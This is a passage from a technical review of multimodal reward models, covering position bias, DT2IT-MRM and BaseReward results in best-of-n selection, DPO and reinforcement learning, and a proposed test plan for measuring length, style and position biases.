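Response order still affects scores published in other papers. When *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reversed every pair in InfoBench, an instruction-following test, the score of one text judge, RM-R1-7B, fell from 81.8% to 69.9%. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises two video benchmarks for judging each pair only once, and uses a majority vote instead.

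Some newer work on images and video does report the effect of order. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives accuracy in both orders and the difference between them. That difference can hide a bias if the correct answers are evenly split between the positions, as explained earlier. *AesRM* (2026), which describes a reward model for the look of videos, reports the flip rate itself, which is below 20%, and about 10% on one of the two tests.

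DT2IT-MRM scores each answer alone, so the order of the answers can't affect its results on the three benchmarks. Swapping the two images in its comparison questions would show whether it has a position bias on those questions.

### Results in use

Zhang and colleagues also used DT2IT-MRM to choose the best of four answers. Each cell below gives the score without selection, then with Skywork-VL Reward, then with DT2IT-MRM.

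| Answering model | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72.1, 76.4, 81.8 | 63.1, 72.2, 74.2 | 51.2, 54.6, 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 74.6, 79.4, 86.6 | 63.4, 73.1, 75.0 | 46.2, 51.9, 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.3, 90.5, 93.3 | 70.6, 78.8, 79.8 | 57.8, 54.9, 58.7 |

DT2IT-MRM gave the best result in all nine cases, though with Qwen2.5-VL on MM-Vet it gained only 0.9 points.

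A second experiment used each reward model to choose the preference pairs for training LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO. Training on DT2IT-MRM's pairs raised the score from 78.7 to 84.6 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, from 60.9 to 73.3 on LLaVA-Wilder, and from 2.93 to 3.18 on MMHal-Bench, which tests for false details on a scale of 0 to 6. With pairs from the best of the other reward models, the scores were 82.5, 64.4 and 3.11.

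These results make it likely that DT2IT-MRM is useful, but they have the same weakness as the benchmarks. GPT-4 models normally grade all four tests, and GPT-5.2 labelled much of DT2IT-MRM's training data. If the graders and GPT-5.2 both prefer full, confident answers, a reward model that learned this preference would get higher grades for it. The biggest DPO gain is on LLaVA-Wilder, a test of open-ended conversation, and the gain on false details is modest. Either a shared preference or a real improvement in helpfulness could produce that pattern.

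BaseReward's reinforcement learning tests show why it helps to include questions with checkable answers, since a conversation test alone would have missed a small loss in mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BaseReward's scores raised its win rate on WildVision, a conversation test, from 48.4% to 54.0%, but its accuracy on MathVista, a mathematics test, fell from 61.8% to 60.9%. Rewarding only exact matches with the known answer lowered the WildVision win rate to 46.4% and raised MathVista accuracy to 63.1%. Combining the two rewards gave 54.0% on WildVision and 64.3% on MathVista.

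Benchmark rank may not predict usefulness. Li, Fan and colleagues retrained a scoring layer on a model's own answers, which an automatic check had marked right or wrong. When this layer chose among the model's captions, the share that mentioned an invented object fell by 5.1 percentage points. Yet it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two layers that brought no such improvement. The same automatic check labelled the captions and measured the result, so the measured improvement is probably too large.

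### A test plan

The following tests would show whether a pipeline like DT2IT-MRM reduces the two biases, and which step deserves the credit.

1. **Change one thing at a time.** Build five training sets from the same prompts, with the same judge and criteria:

| Set | Answers to each prompt | Second scoring pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | From one model | None |
| B | From several models | None |
| C | From one model | Listwise, same order |
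| D | From one model | Listwise, reversed order |
| E | From one model | Pointwise |

Comparing A with B measures the effect of sampling both answers from the same model. Answers from several models differ more in quality than answers from one, so B should use pairs with score gaps similar to those in A. C removes labels that change by chance, so D's advantage over C measures what correcting for position adds. Comparing E with D shows whether scoring each answer alone is worth the extra calls.

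2. **Match the amount of data.** Use the same number of pairs in each set and check the length of the answers as well. In one of Li, Fan and colleagues' comparisons, two sets of 15,000 pairs contained 6.1 million and 2.6 million tokens. Remove any overlap with the test data from every set, and train each version at least three times, because differences of a point can arise by chance.

3. **Shuffle the order.** Run the swap test described earlier on the judge and on any reward model that reads two answers together, and report accuracy alongside the flip rate.

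4. **Remove the image.** Run each reward model with and without images, as in the earlier tests. If debiasing worked, accuracy should depend more on the image than before.

5. **Set style against correctness.** Test pairs in which the better answer is the plainer or shorter one. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, did this for five text reward models, using real votes in which people preferred the answer with the less favoured style. Before any correction, accuracy ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%, and their method raised it by 18.0 points on average. As with the length tests described earlier, the set also needs an equal number of pairs in which the better answer is the longer or more formatted one. The aim is similar accuracy on both kinds.

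6. **Test the reward model in use.** Let it choose among answers from the model that it will help to train. Compare its choices with a random pick and with the longest answer. If the longest answer does nearly as well, the grader probably rewards length. People should grade a sample, and some questions should have checkable answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate quality, needless length and flattery separately, which makes it harder for a gain in one to hide a loss in another.

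Developers should decide before the test what would count as success. For one comparison, Kirin set the rule that a lead was real if its 95% interval lay entirely above zero, and that any advantage was below one point if the interval lay entirely below one point. Otherwise, the question stayed open. The test also has to be large enough. If exactly one of two reward models is right on 20% of pairs, a test with 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 2.8 points for the difference in their accuracy. Detecting a gain of 1.8 points, which is what pointwise scoring produced, would take at least 2,400 pairs.
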